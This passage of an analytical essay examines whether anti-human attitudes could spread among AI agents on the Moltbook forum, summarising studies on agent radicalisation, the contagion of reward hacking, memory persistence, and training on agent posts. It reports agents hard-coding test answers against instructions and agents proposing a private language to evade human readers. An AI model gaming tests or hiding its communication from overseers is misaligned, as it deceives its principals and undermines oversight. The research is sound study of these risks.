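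Negative claims about human competence come from a wider group, equivalent to 175 accounts writing equally often. These claims may spread more easily, or many agents may have reached them independently because they do similar work and run on similar models.

### Experiments in which one agent influences another

Under favourable conditions, one model can push another towards an extreme. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents held 30-turn conversations. One agent, the target, played a person with the background of a real survey respondent. The other, the influencer, first found out what mattered to the target and then tried to make either that belief or an unimportant one more extreme. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

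Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence. Both approaches made the target more extreme than the controls did, but reinforcing an important belief had a larger effect. The effect also carried over to a related belief. For a target that cared about satisfying jobs, the related belief might be that meaningful work is essential to mental health.

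By this logic, an agent whose SOUL.md already contains contempt for humans should be the easiest to push further. But the experiment differs from Moltbook in most other ways. The influencer was told to radicalise its partner and had its full attention, while agents on Moltbook rarely exchange more than one message. The targets were role-playing as people, and both agents used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The difference in conversation length may matter less, since most of the increase came early.

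The spread of cheating between agents is much easier to demonstrate than the spread of claims about humans. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it by writing code that simply produced the answer it expected, though the instructions forbade this. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated this way. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

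Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One agent was designed to cheat in every round. The share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The team experiments provide the causal evidence that studies of Moltbook lack, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw.

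Contempt for humans wouldn't necessarily spread in the same way. A cheat is useful because it shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Agents that saw a snippet containing a working cheat, with no sign that a teammate had written it, cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without the snippet. The claim that humans are slow doesn't help an agent complete a task, unless the task is to get attention.

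Copying also depended on the official label, falling from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Moltbook's nearest equivalent to that label is the upvote, which carries little information, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Agents in a team are also all working on the problem that the cheat solves, whereas an agent on a forum can read a complaint about humans and then write about something else.

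One result suggests that arguing for a behaviour adds little to demonstrating it. When the cheating agent also recommended its cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 teammates cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. If forums work similarly, a manifesto may persuade few agents, and a reply objecting to it could have more effect than the manifesto itself.

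Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Moltbook's agents run on a mixture of models, so an idea that spreads quickly among agents running one model might not spread among those running another.

### From one session to the next

A claim also has to last beyond the end of a session. In Vaid's experiments, much of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when the session ended. Agents that had seen one moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and chance could easily explain the difference from 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

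An agent's notes can carry an attitude further when someone asks the agent to reflect, as in the overwork experiment. An ordinary log of a visit to Moltbook is probably more like the notes in Vaid's study.

A claim spreads from one agent's post to another's through memory only if the second agent reads it, saves a note, loads the note later and decides to post about it. If agents note one in ten of the claims they read, load half of those notes in later visits, and post about one in ten of the claims they load, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of readers pass a claim on. A post would then need 200 readers, on average, to produce one new post that repeats the claim. These rates are invented to illustrate how quickly losses compound across the steps.

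*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested ideas designed to get through this process on a small simulated forum called Clawstagram. Returning agents often recognised the names of the same few agents, which may have made reposting seem pointless. The researchers still think a self-spreading idea would succeed more easily there than on Moltbook, where posts cover many more subjects.

### Training on agents' posts

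Reading a post leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training on it doesn't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents that trains only on its own output must gradually lose its safety. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied favouritism between groups.) They represent safe behaviour as an ideal probability distribution over texts, π*. In every round, the agents write texts, and the models then train on a sample of them. No new information about π* enters, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives:

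I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here Θₜ stands for the models' weights after round t, and I, the mutual information, measures how much information the weights contain about π*. In this process, the models can lose information about safe behaviour but can't regain it. Rare behaviour is the most likely to be lost. If a particular kind of refusal appears once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), which would leave the next models with no examples of it to train on.

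Moltbook doesn't meet the conditions of this argument. Its agents don't retrain on the forum, their operators keep giving them instructions, and many of them read the rest of the internet. The inequality also allows the information to stay the same, so on its own it doesn't show that safety must decline. A loss of safety wouldn't necessarily mean more hostility to humans either, since a sample can miss a rare hostile manifesto as easily as a rare refusal. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that closed societies of agents can amplify harmful talk, but its theory is about models that retrain.

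To measure the effect of training, Brach and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and another on the same number of Reddit samples. They tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They also had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate on a scale from 1 to 100 how aligned the models' answers to other questions were.

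| Strength of training | TruthfulQA, Moltbook | TruthfulQA, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Reddit posts did almost as much damage as Moltbook posts, and slightly more at the lowest strength, so the fall from 36.6% to 18.7% isn't proof that agents' posts are especially harmful to a model. The alignment scores don't show a special danger from Moltbook either. They fell most at medium strength, where the margins of error were about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit, and at high strength the Moltbook model scored nearly as well as the original. Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is mostly a "harmless slopocalypse".

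Neither test measures a model's attitude toward humans, so a model could become more contemptuous of them without its scores changing. Researchers could check this by having all the models write forum posts and counting the negative generalisations about humans. The Reddit model would be essential here too, because Reddit users also complain about people.

Fine-tuning exaggerates the likely effect on future models because it trains only on forum text. The posts in the study contain about 23 million tokens, or about 0.002% of a trillion-token training set, and large models often train on more. Hostile posts make up a tiny part of those 23 million tokens. Future models may encounter the manifestos more often in news stories about Moltbook, which repeatedly quote the same few lines, than in the original posts.

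### The human audience

People have probably done more than agents to spread the most hostile claims. Zhang and colleagues found anti-human keywords in only 0.47% of posts, but Tom's Guide and other outlets made such posts seem common.

A strong preference for sharing shocking posts would be enough to produce this impression. If people were 50 times as likely to share an anti-human post as any other, such posts would make up 19% of what they shared. Nobody has measured the real preference, but people clearly found notes about port numbers and error logs less appealing than shocking posts.

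Famous people added to the attention. Li quotes Elon Musk, who called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, who described it as "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". These remarks encouraged people to view the site as the opening of a science-fiction story, and a call to overthrow humanity fits that story better than a bug report does. But neither remark mentioned hostility to humans or singled out the manifestos. Li also reports that a memecoin rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines were sentient, which gave its holders a financial reason to promote posts that made agents seem alive.

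It is less clear whether this attention made agents write more hostile posts. Li dates the first anti-human post to 01:01 UTC on 30 January, the day the site became widely known. By then Moltbook had only about 445 posts in Holtz's count. At the 0.43% rate Li found for the period before the shutdown, one would expect about two of those to be anti-human, so the lack of earlier ones is only weak evidence that hostility began when the site became widely known. Attention could still have encouraged hostility, since some new operators told their agents to go viral and could see on X which posts had succeeded.

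The human audience did give agents a new subject. Early press reports that Holtz cites describe agents writing about the novelty of being observed. After eudaemon_0's complaint about screenshots led other agents to propose a private language, people shared screenshots about secret languages too, and some of those screenshots were linked to accounts selling messaging apps. In this case, talk about humans grew through a loop between agents and people, rather than among agents alone.

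Cha and Kim found that agents on Moltbook regularly repost and discuss outside events, and that posts about legal rulings, security incidents and new AI achievements drew 27% to 60% more comments than other posts. A story about hostile agents could return to Moltbook in the same way and prompt more posts like the ones it described. To test this, researchers could list the most widely shared screenshots, note when each began to spread, and check whether similar claims then became more common on Moltbook than claims from equally hostile posts that nobody shared.
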